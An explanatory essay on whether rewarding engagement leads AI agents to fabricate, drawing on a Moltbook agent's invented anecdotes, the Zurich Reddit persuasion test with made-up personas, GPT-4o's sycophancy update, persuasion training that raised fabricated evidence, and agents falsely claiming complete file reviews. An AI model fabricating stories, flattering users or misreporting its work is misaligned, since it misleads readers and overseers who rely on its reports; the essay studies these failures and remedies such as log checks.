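The owner gave conflicting accounts of the instructions. The owner first wrote that the agent's only instruction was to get followers. When a reader asked for the exact prompt, the owner said there hadn't really been one. By this second account, the agent was first told to post about what it felt like, then at some point to maximize its followers if it was comfortable doing so, and later to do whatever it wanted. If the agent invented the task before it was told to maximize followers, a wish for followers can't explain the invention.

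No training took place, so the model's weights stayed the same throughout. The claim about months of work was in the agent's first post, before it could have seen any reaction to its own writing. The report therefore shows a tendency the model already had, not one it learned from likes.

It also gives only a rough idea of how strong the tendency was. The three false posts were about 8 percent of the 39 on the account when the owner questioned the agent, but the owner didn't report checking all the others. There was also no second account with the same model and no mention of followers to provide a base rate.

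### What the agent said about its motives

When the owner asked about the 14 files, the agent replied that it had made up a specific-sounding anecdote because it lacked real experiences to draw on. It said that its later posts described things that had happened, and that the real material had turned out to be better. This matches the earlier argument that a shortage of good true stories creates the motive to invent.

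The owner then brought up the three days mentioned in one of those later posts. The agent now answered that it had chosen the number for effect. In another reply, it blamed the platform, where specific details earn engagement and nobody checks how long a program has been running. In the earlier condition for when fabrication is worthwhile, the gain G is high and the chance of exposure d is close to zero.

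That may be right, but the agent's own account is weak evidence for it. The agent dropped its first explanation at the next question. When asked about an old post, a language model writes a plausible reply based on the record available to it, and that reply may not match what produced the post. The questions also pointed out the errors, which made the agent likely to say it had embellished. The three-day figure could have been an honest mistake, since language models are bad at keeping track of time, as the owner had noted about another of the agent's claims.

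Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* remarks that asking AIs what they were thinking when they posted "just passes the buck back a level", because we don't know how to interpret the answer either. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), six people passed a set of standard questions to their agents. The replies include claims that the agent is "not performing for an audience" and that posts get engagement when they are honest about not knowing something. Records of what Moltbook's audience rewarded are a better guide than these self-reports.

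### Did agents post more after a popular post?

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that operates on the owner's computer (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*).

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents through the site's first month and concluded that the agents respond strongly to social rewards. The researchers calculated the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted post. This share averaged about 60 percent for the agents with the most karma and fell steadily to about 35 percent for agents in the middle of the ranking, who had a karma of 5.

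So only agents toward the top of the ranking posted more after their biggest success than before it. The lower figures are roughly what chance would produce. If an agent has n posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, the average share that comes afterward is

(n − 1)/(2n)

because the popular post counts toward the total but not toward the posts after it. This gives 33 percent for an agent with three posts, 43 percent for one with seven (the average on the site) and almost 50 percent for one with a hundred. If agents with little karma also tend to have few posts, the share will rise with karma even if votes have no effect.

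Chance doesn't explain the 60 percent, but other events might. On February 9, agents published 356,389 posts containing commands for a new crypto token, 96 percent of that day's posts. Posts with such commands make up 57 percent of the dataset. If an agent wrote its most popular post in the first week and joined the token rush in the second, its later posts would look like a response to upvotes unless the analysis excluded token posts.

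The same problem affects the second result. Feng and colleagues measured how closely each agent's posts resembled its persona, the short description on its profile. The resemblance fell for 71 percent of 9,214 agents after their most popular post, and the average similarity score dropped from 0.345 to 0.256. But token commands resemble hardly any agent's persona, so posting them would lower the score. They also found that agents generally drifted away from their personas during their first week, whether or not they had a popular post, so some decline would have happened anyway.

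A before-and-after comparison needs a control, such as the same calculation around a randomly chosen post. Without one, these results don't show that upvotes caused either change.

### A test with shuffled votes

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, included a control of this kind. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive batches, for example of ten. In each batch they picked out the 30 percent with the best scores and the 30 percent with the worst, then checked whether the next batch was closer in meaning to the successful posts and further from the unsuccessful ones. Their measure is

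net progress = change in distance from the worst posts − change in distance from the best posts

If an agent's distance from its best posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and its distance from its worst posts rises from 0.30 to 0.35, its net progress is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The calculation was then repeated with the scores randomly shuffled within each batch, to show how much apparent progress arises when votes can't have influenced the agent.

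The real and shuffled results were almost identical, and both centered on zero, whether the comparison used meaning or wording. On average, agents didn't write more of what had earned them upvotes.

This is better evidence than MoltNet's on whether votes changed what agents wrote, but it doesn't rule out that some agents learned to fabricate emotional stories. An average over all agents could hide a small number whose owners had told them to seek followers. Comparing posts by meaning would also miss many lies. A post about a program that ran for three days is close in meaning to one about a program that ran for an hour, so an agent could learn to exaggerate without the comparison detecting it.

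Li and colleagues also asked agents on the site to name influential users or representative posts. The agents reached no consensus and often referred to things that didn't exist. Upvotes aren't needed to explain these fabrications, which show that agents make things up even when they have little to gain.

### Votes that carried little information

One reason the agents did not adapt may be that Moltbook's votes gave them little to learn from. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues analyzed 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days in *Form Without Function* (2026). More than half the posts and 97.3 percent of the comments got no upvotes. Post length accounted for only about 0.4 percent of the variation in upvotes (a correlation of 0.063). The agent with the most karma had published just four posts.

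Replies followed a different pattern. Posts of up to ten words drew some engagement 17 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for posts of 500 words or more. This partly supports Opus 4.6's claim that detail attracts engagement, since an invented anecdote makes a post longer. But a true anecdote also adds length, and many of the ignored short posts may have been token commands.

Most authors wouldn't have noticed the difference, because 91 percent never commented in their own threads. The typical first comment arrived within a minute and shared almost no words with the post, so an agent trying to please this audience would have had trouble working out what readers liked.

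Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute much of the agents' behavior to a checklist that each agent fetches from Moltbook's server and carries out every 30 minutes. When Moltbook changed a firm limit, such as how often agents could post, their behavior changed at once. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. This suggests that on Moltbook an owner's instruction to gain followers would influence an agent more than the followers themselves.

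An experiment on the site gives evidence that instructions matter. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents there for a week and varied one part of their setup at a time. Changing only the file that describes an agent's personality changed the average length of its posts and comments from 9 words to 261. The researchers didn't check whether any of the writing was true. The same design could answer much of the original question if they told half the agents to gain followers and added the comparison with logs suggested earlier.

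### Posts that people wrote

Many of the best-known Moltbook posts aren't evidence about AI agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes how Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, traced several of the most viral screenshots. They came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. These screenshots helped prompt headlines about agents becoming conscious. The people behind them got attention by inventing stories about machines, much like people who post AI-written dramas as news.

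Anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name. Huamani reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents, and that one of the researchers had used his own agent to register a million accounts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of activity, could not determine whether a given agent acts on its own, follows a person's directions or is a person.

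There were too many comments, posted too quickly, for people to have written them all. Astral Codex Ten suspects that human involvement ranged from owners who told an agent to post whatever it liked to owners who dictated the text, and warns that any especially interesting post may have begun with a person. This uncertainty makes it hard to count fabrications by agents, even when a post is plainly false. A sad story about an owner's mother might come from an agent trying to gain followers, an owner who suggested the topic, or an owner who typed every word.

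Some unlikely stories on Moltbook also turned out to be true. An agent called Emma described something it said had happened the previous year, before its software was available to most people, and other agents doubted it. Astral Codex Ten then found a Reddit comment from eight months earlier in which a person told the same story and called the assistant Emma.

### Invented lives on r/changemyview

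Moltbook's readers are mostly other agents, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI accounts on people without telling them. From November 2024 to March 2025, the AI accounts commented on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user whose mind has changed awards the commenter a "delta".

The AI accounts invented personal histories to suit their arguments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the forum's moderators as saying that one account wrote as a rape victim, one as a trauma counselor and one as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) reproduces a comment about immigration in which an account invents a Hispanic wife, her parents' arrival from El Salvador,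 her father's amnesty in 1993 and her aunts' politics.

The models had permission to invent personal histories. Willison quotes a prompt, from a document of prompts planned for the study, that forbids deception and lying about "facts and real events" but allows the model to "make up a persona" and share past experiences. It also suggests personal stories and appeals to emotion as possible strategies. So the invented lives show that models will fabricate moving details when their instructions allow it, but not that the models learned to fabricate by pursuing deltas.

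In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analyzed the 1,532 comments that the moderators released. A language model labeled 43 percent of them as claiming a first-person identity, such as a profession or nationality, and 65 percent as drawing authority from personal experience. Since a language model also wrote the comments, it must have invented nearly all of those experiences. These rates are high, but the prompt invited personas, so they aren't a base rate for models in general.

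The researchers did train one version on success. Their preliminary report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three:

| Version | How it worked | Comments that won a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Several models saw only the post. | 17% |
| Personalized | The same models also received the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. | 18% |
| Community-aligned | GPT-4o, fine-tuned on past comments that had won deltas, wrote the reply. | 9% |
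| Human commenters | For comparison | 3% |

The fine-tuned version did worst of the three. It learned by imitating human commenters, who were less persuasive than the untuned models, so training on their successful comments may have made it write more like them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the other two versions also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a large Llama model.

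Training a model to imitate successful comments could increase fabrication even if all of those comments were honest. When a nurse wins a delta with a true story from the ward, a model trained on the comment learns to write "as a nurse", which is false when the model writes it. We can't tell whether this happened in Zurich's test because, as Jaidka and Ahmed point out, the released comments aren't labeled by version.

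All three versions also used a selection step, similar to the choice among twelve replies in the persuasion experiments. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a language model judged them in a knockout tournament to choose the comment. If 10 percent of drafts contained an invented experience and the judge always preferred those, 81 percent of the posted comments would contain one (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

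It is also unclear how much the invented lives contributed to the deltas. Willison argues that they undermine the comparison with people, since the result might only show that debaters who can make up personal stories beat those who stick to the truth. That is possible, but human commenters can lie too. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that telling AI to use personal stories did not make it more persuasive in private chats. A forum might be different, because readers there believed that a person was speaking from experience. To settle this, the experiment would have needed accounts that were not allowed to invent a persona.

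### The dispute over the Zurich test

The researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologized. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule and that telling users would have made the study impossible. The university's ethics committee had approved the project. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the work, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important.

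The moderators replied that persuasion could be studied without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the test one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, where debate depends on users trusting that they are talking to people. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers also gave up using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

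A researcher read every comment before it was posted on the forum, but was looking for harmful content, and the invented biographies passed. According to the preliminary report, no user ever suggested that the accounts were AI. The moderators found out because the researchers told them. An agent that tells such stories to strangers may have a very small chance of being exposed.

### When ChatGPT learned from users' ratings

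Unlike Moltbook and the Zurich test, OpenAI's work on ChatGPT involved something close to training a model on its own audience's reactions. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter users. The company wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

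A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

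A small example shows how adding a reasonable signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer's advantage is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Training favors honesty as long as the ratings make up less than a third of the reward. Above that, it favors flattery, even though the signal that penalizes flattery is still present.

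The ratings were one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that they may have combined to cause the problem. Outsiders can't separate these effects because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with and without the ratings.

Before release, OpenAI tests updates on a small number of users and looks at measures that include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that has learned to earn good ratings by flattery will tend to do well. Futurism reports that some expert testers had noticed that the model's behavior seemed off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

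OpenAI's update is the best real-world evidence that rewarding a model for users' approval can make it less sincere, and it agrees with the experiments on simulated ratings. But flattery, such as telling a user that a mediocre business plan is brilliant, is different from fabricating an event, such as inventing a customer who loved the plan. OpenAI described flattery and gave no figures on whether the update also made fabrication more common.

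## Tests of rewards that make accuracy count

If rewarding engagement causes a model to fabricate, adding accuracy to the reward should make it fabricate less. This change can reduce the reward for an invented story, make the story more likely to be detected, or reduce the need to invent one.

### Headlines scored for popularity and faithfulness

Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, trained a program to write headlines that were both popular and faithful to the article. One part of the program picks a sentence from the article and another rewrites it. The reward was

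word overlap with the human-written headline + predicted popularity

The popularity score came from a model trained to predict whether a Daily Mail headline had drawn more comments than the median. It was right 65 percent of the time.

In a survey, 73 people compared these headlines with those of a similar program trained without the popularity score, and preferred these in 236 of 374 choices (63 percent). Word overlap fell slightly, from 30.3 to 29.5 out of 100, and participants rated the two programs' headlines about equally relevant.

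So the trade-off was small, but word overlap is a poor measure of truth. Changing 78 deaths to 800 keeps nearly all of a headline's words, while accurate rewording changes many of them. This reward reduces the benefit of departing from the human headline, whether or not the new headline is false.

### A penalty for fabricated evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct penalty. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, and a larger one played the juror. The prosecutor received a list of evidence, argued in three rounds and earned a reward for raising the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. A judge model could identify fabrications by comparing the arguments with the list.

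Facing a skeptical juror, the models made about one fabricated claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. One trained model cited a handwritten note that wasn't in the evidence. Fabrication increased even though the instructions told the models to be honest. Similarly, one of El and Zou's models invented more numbers despite an instruction to stay faithful to the facts.

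Arguments with fabricated evidence also tended to persuade the juror more, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found no such advantage with real people. A likely reason is that the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so the design left almost no chance of the fabrication being exposed.

Wei and colleagues then listed eleven forbidden tactics, such as fabricating evidence or pressuring the juror, and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one the prosecutor used. Since the juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9, using three tactics would cancel even the largest possible gain. The penalty reduced the number of tactics per trial by 55 to 57 percent. When the models first trained on honest arguments by a stronger model, the reduction was 60 to 72 percent.

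Honesty came with a smaller gain in persuasiveness. With the penalty alone, training increased the juror's change of belief by about 27 percent. Without a penalty, training on persuasion had increased it by about 75 percent in the smaller model and more than doubled it in the larger one.

The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts, possibly because it counted each tactic only once per trial. After inventing one witness, a prosecutor could invent five more without any further penalty. A penalty for each false claim would remove that loophole.

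This measure lowers the gain from fabrication and makes detection likely, because the judge reads every argument. Instructions alone did much less. Before persuasion training, a detailed list of forbidden tactics reduced their use by 6 percent in one model and 14 percent in the other, and the effect faded as that training went on. The models identified the prohibited tactics in their written reasoning but used them anyway. Training them to recognize fabricated claims made them nearly perfect at doing so but barely changed how many forbidden tactics they used.

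### Scoring well by saying less

The prosecutor's list made checking easy. For open-ended questions, developers can have a program split an answer into separate claims and search the web for evidence. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used such a checker to train a small Llama model. If an answer makes T claims and the checker finds support for F of them, the reward is

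F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. R is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above the original model's, and 0 otherwise, which discourages irrelevant answers. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

If the reward measures only accuracy, a model can score well by stating one safe fact and stopping. Adding 1 to T reduces this advantage. One correct claim then scores 1/2, while nine correct claims out of ten score 9/11, or 0.82. The table shows results for different versions of the reward, averaged over six sets of questions.

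| What the reward included | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Without the relevance term, the model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model in an early experiment said he was an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law.

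Other accuracy rewards did make models say less. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), answers became much shorter within a few training steps, because a short answer is less likely to contain an unsupported sentence. Models can exploit an accuracy score, as they can an engagement score, because both are proxies. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), models rewarded for faithfulness to their sources learned to copy from them.

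It is also unclear how much these methods improve accuracy. Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained the same Llama model with five published methods, including Chen and colleagues', and found no substantial improvement over the original model (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026). One method cut the average number of claims in a biography from about 28 to less than one. But they used only a tenth of the original training for Chen and colleagues' method, so its failure is weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' result.

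Saying less can be desirable when the alternative is making something up. Another of the five methods gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability c of being correct can expect

2c − (1 − c) = 3c − 1

points from answering. This is more than the 1 point for declining only if c is above two thirds. Such a reward reduces the need to invent, and the photo-sorting agent could similarly earn a few points for skipping a dull hour. The danger is that it might stop posting altogether. In some of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model learned to refuse nearly everything.

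### Why personal stories are hard to check

A search engine can help check a claim about the French Open, but no public document records whether an agent's owner wept over a photograph. The checker that Amatya and colleagues used extracts only verifiable claims, and it gives true claims that lack evidence the same label as false ones. If the checker skips personal stories, the agent can invent them freely. If it marks them as unsupported, true stories would lose as many points as false ones, so the agent would have a reason to avoid personal stories but no reason to tell true ones.

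A partial check may only change what the agent lies about. Suppose the agent gains 50 points for inventing a story and loses 100 if caught, and the check catches 90 percent of lies about the script but none about the owner's family. The agent then loses 40 points on average when it lies about the script, but still gains 50 when it lies about the family.

### Activity logs as the missing record

There is often a record of an agent's own actions. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the OpenClaw software behind many Moltbook agents stores their full history of conversations and tool use on the owner's computer. Moltbook and its readers can't see these logs, so checking against them would have to involve the owner. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a program that compares the actions an agent reports with those on record and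 calculates a score from 0 to 1. The program can verify what an agent did, but not the agent's stated intentions or reasoning.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, then checked each model's reports against its logs. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 53 percent falsely claimed that the review was complete and another 27 percent didn't mention the unread files.

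These agents had no audience or likes, so removing engagement from the reward wouldn't be enough to make agents report honestly. Smyth and colleagues suggest that earlier training may have rewarded reports that merely looked successful. *EnvOpt* (2026) gives an example of such a reward. One agent admitted that a delivery had failed and another claimed that it had succeeded. Both later completed the task and received full marks because the checker evaluated only the final result, not the log.

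Smyth and colleagues report that after OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting that they couldn't do the tasks. Three later OpenAI models still gave misleading reports about 94 percent of the reviews they left incomplete. We can't tell whether the training helped without comparing these models to a version that skipped it.

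Using logs in a reward also requires a reliable judge. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. A language model checked 99 of the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle and accepted 66, but a human coder agreed with only 29 of those 66. An agent trained with such a judge would often be rewarded for unsupported claims. Stricter systems are in development. For example, *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes training tasks whose rewards depend on records that the agent can't alter.

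No published test appears to compare agents' social media posts with their logs, or to train an agent on likes minus a penalty for mismatches. The nearest test may be *QUACK* (2026), which uses a game's event log to check what AI players say about where they were and what they saw.

Checking posts against logs would mainly make fabrications more likely to be caught. But logs could also reduce an agent's need to invent details, because they contain true ones it might otherwise overlook, such as the script's crash.

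### Trust buttons

Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, tested whether people share more accurately when others can react with "trust" and "distrust" instead of "like" and "dislike". Their six experiments had 951 participants in total and used simulated platforms with posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true.

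In the first experiment, 106 people could react to 100 posts with any of the four buttons. Their trust and distrust reactions separated true posts from false ones better than their likes and dislikes did.

In the next experiment, 288 other people decided which posts to share and saw how many reactions each shared post received. The main measure was the percentage of true posts they shared minus the percentage of false ones:

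| Reactions shown | One type of reaction (288 people) | Both positive and negative (391 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Like or dislike | 8.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Trust or distrust | 18.0 points | 10.1 points |

The two columns come from separate experiments, and both results replicated with new participants. Compared with likes and dislikes, the trust buttons had effect sizes (partial η²) of 0.06 and 0.03, where 0.01 is conventionally small and 0.06 medium. People didn't share less overall, and with both trust and distrust counts they shared more.

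The buttons lower the gain from falsehoods that readers recognize. But judging by the averages from the first experiment, people clicked "trust" on about 33 percent of the true posts and 23 percent of the false ones, so a false post received about 70 percent as many trust clicks as a true one. A convincing made-up story about a mother's death might receive even more. Trust buttons depend on readers' judgment, as does ranking by what readers say they want, and readers can't check whether private events happened.

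The participants also chose from existing posts, half of which were true, rather than writing their own. The experiments therefore don't show what someone would do with nothing true and interesting to share.

### Cutting reach and pay

On X, volunteers can attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) studied 40,078 posts for which users had proposed notes. Once a note appeared, a post got 46 percent fewer reposts and 44 percent fewer likes than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 12 and 13 percent, because much of the engagement came before the note.

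This wouldn't be enough for the agent with one true anecdote. If an invented story would earn 100 likes and the true one 50, a 13 percent reduction would still leave the invented story ahead, with 87.

Corrections seem to matter even less for an agent that wants followers. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) tracked the accounts behind 3,516 corrected posts and found no meaningful loss of followers. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports its main finding in its title. Community Notes raise the chance of detection, but L, the loss from exposure, remains small.

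Platforms can also refuse to pay for false posts (demonetization). The operators in Veles mostly gave up American politics when it stopped paying, but that didn't test withholding pay from false posts in particular.

The earlier example shows roughly how often a platform would have to catch false posts. If an invented story earns 100 points when it goes unexposed and nothing otherwise, its expected value is 100(1 − d), where d is the chance of exposure. An agent whose best true story is worth 50 points therefore gains from inventing one unless the platform catches at least half of its false posts. The threshold falls to 17 percent for an agent with five anecdotes and 2 percent for one with fifty. Demonetization would thus be least effective at deterring agents with few true stories to tell.
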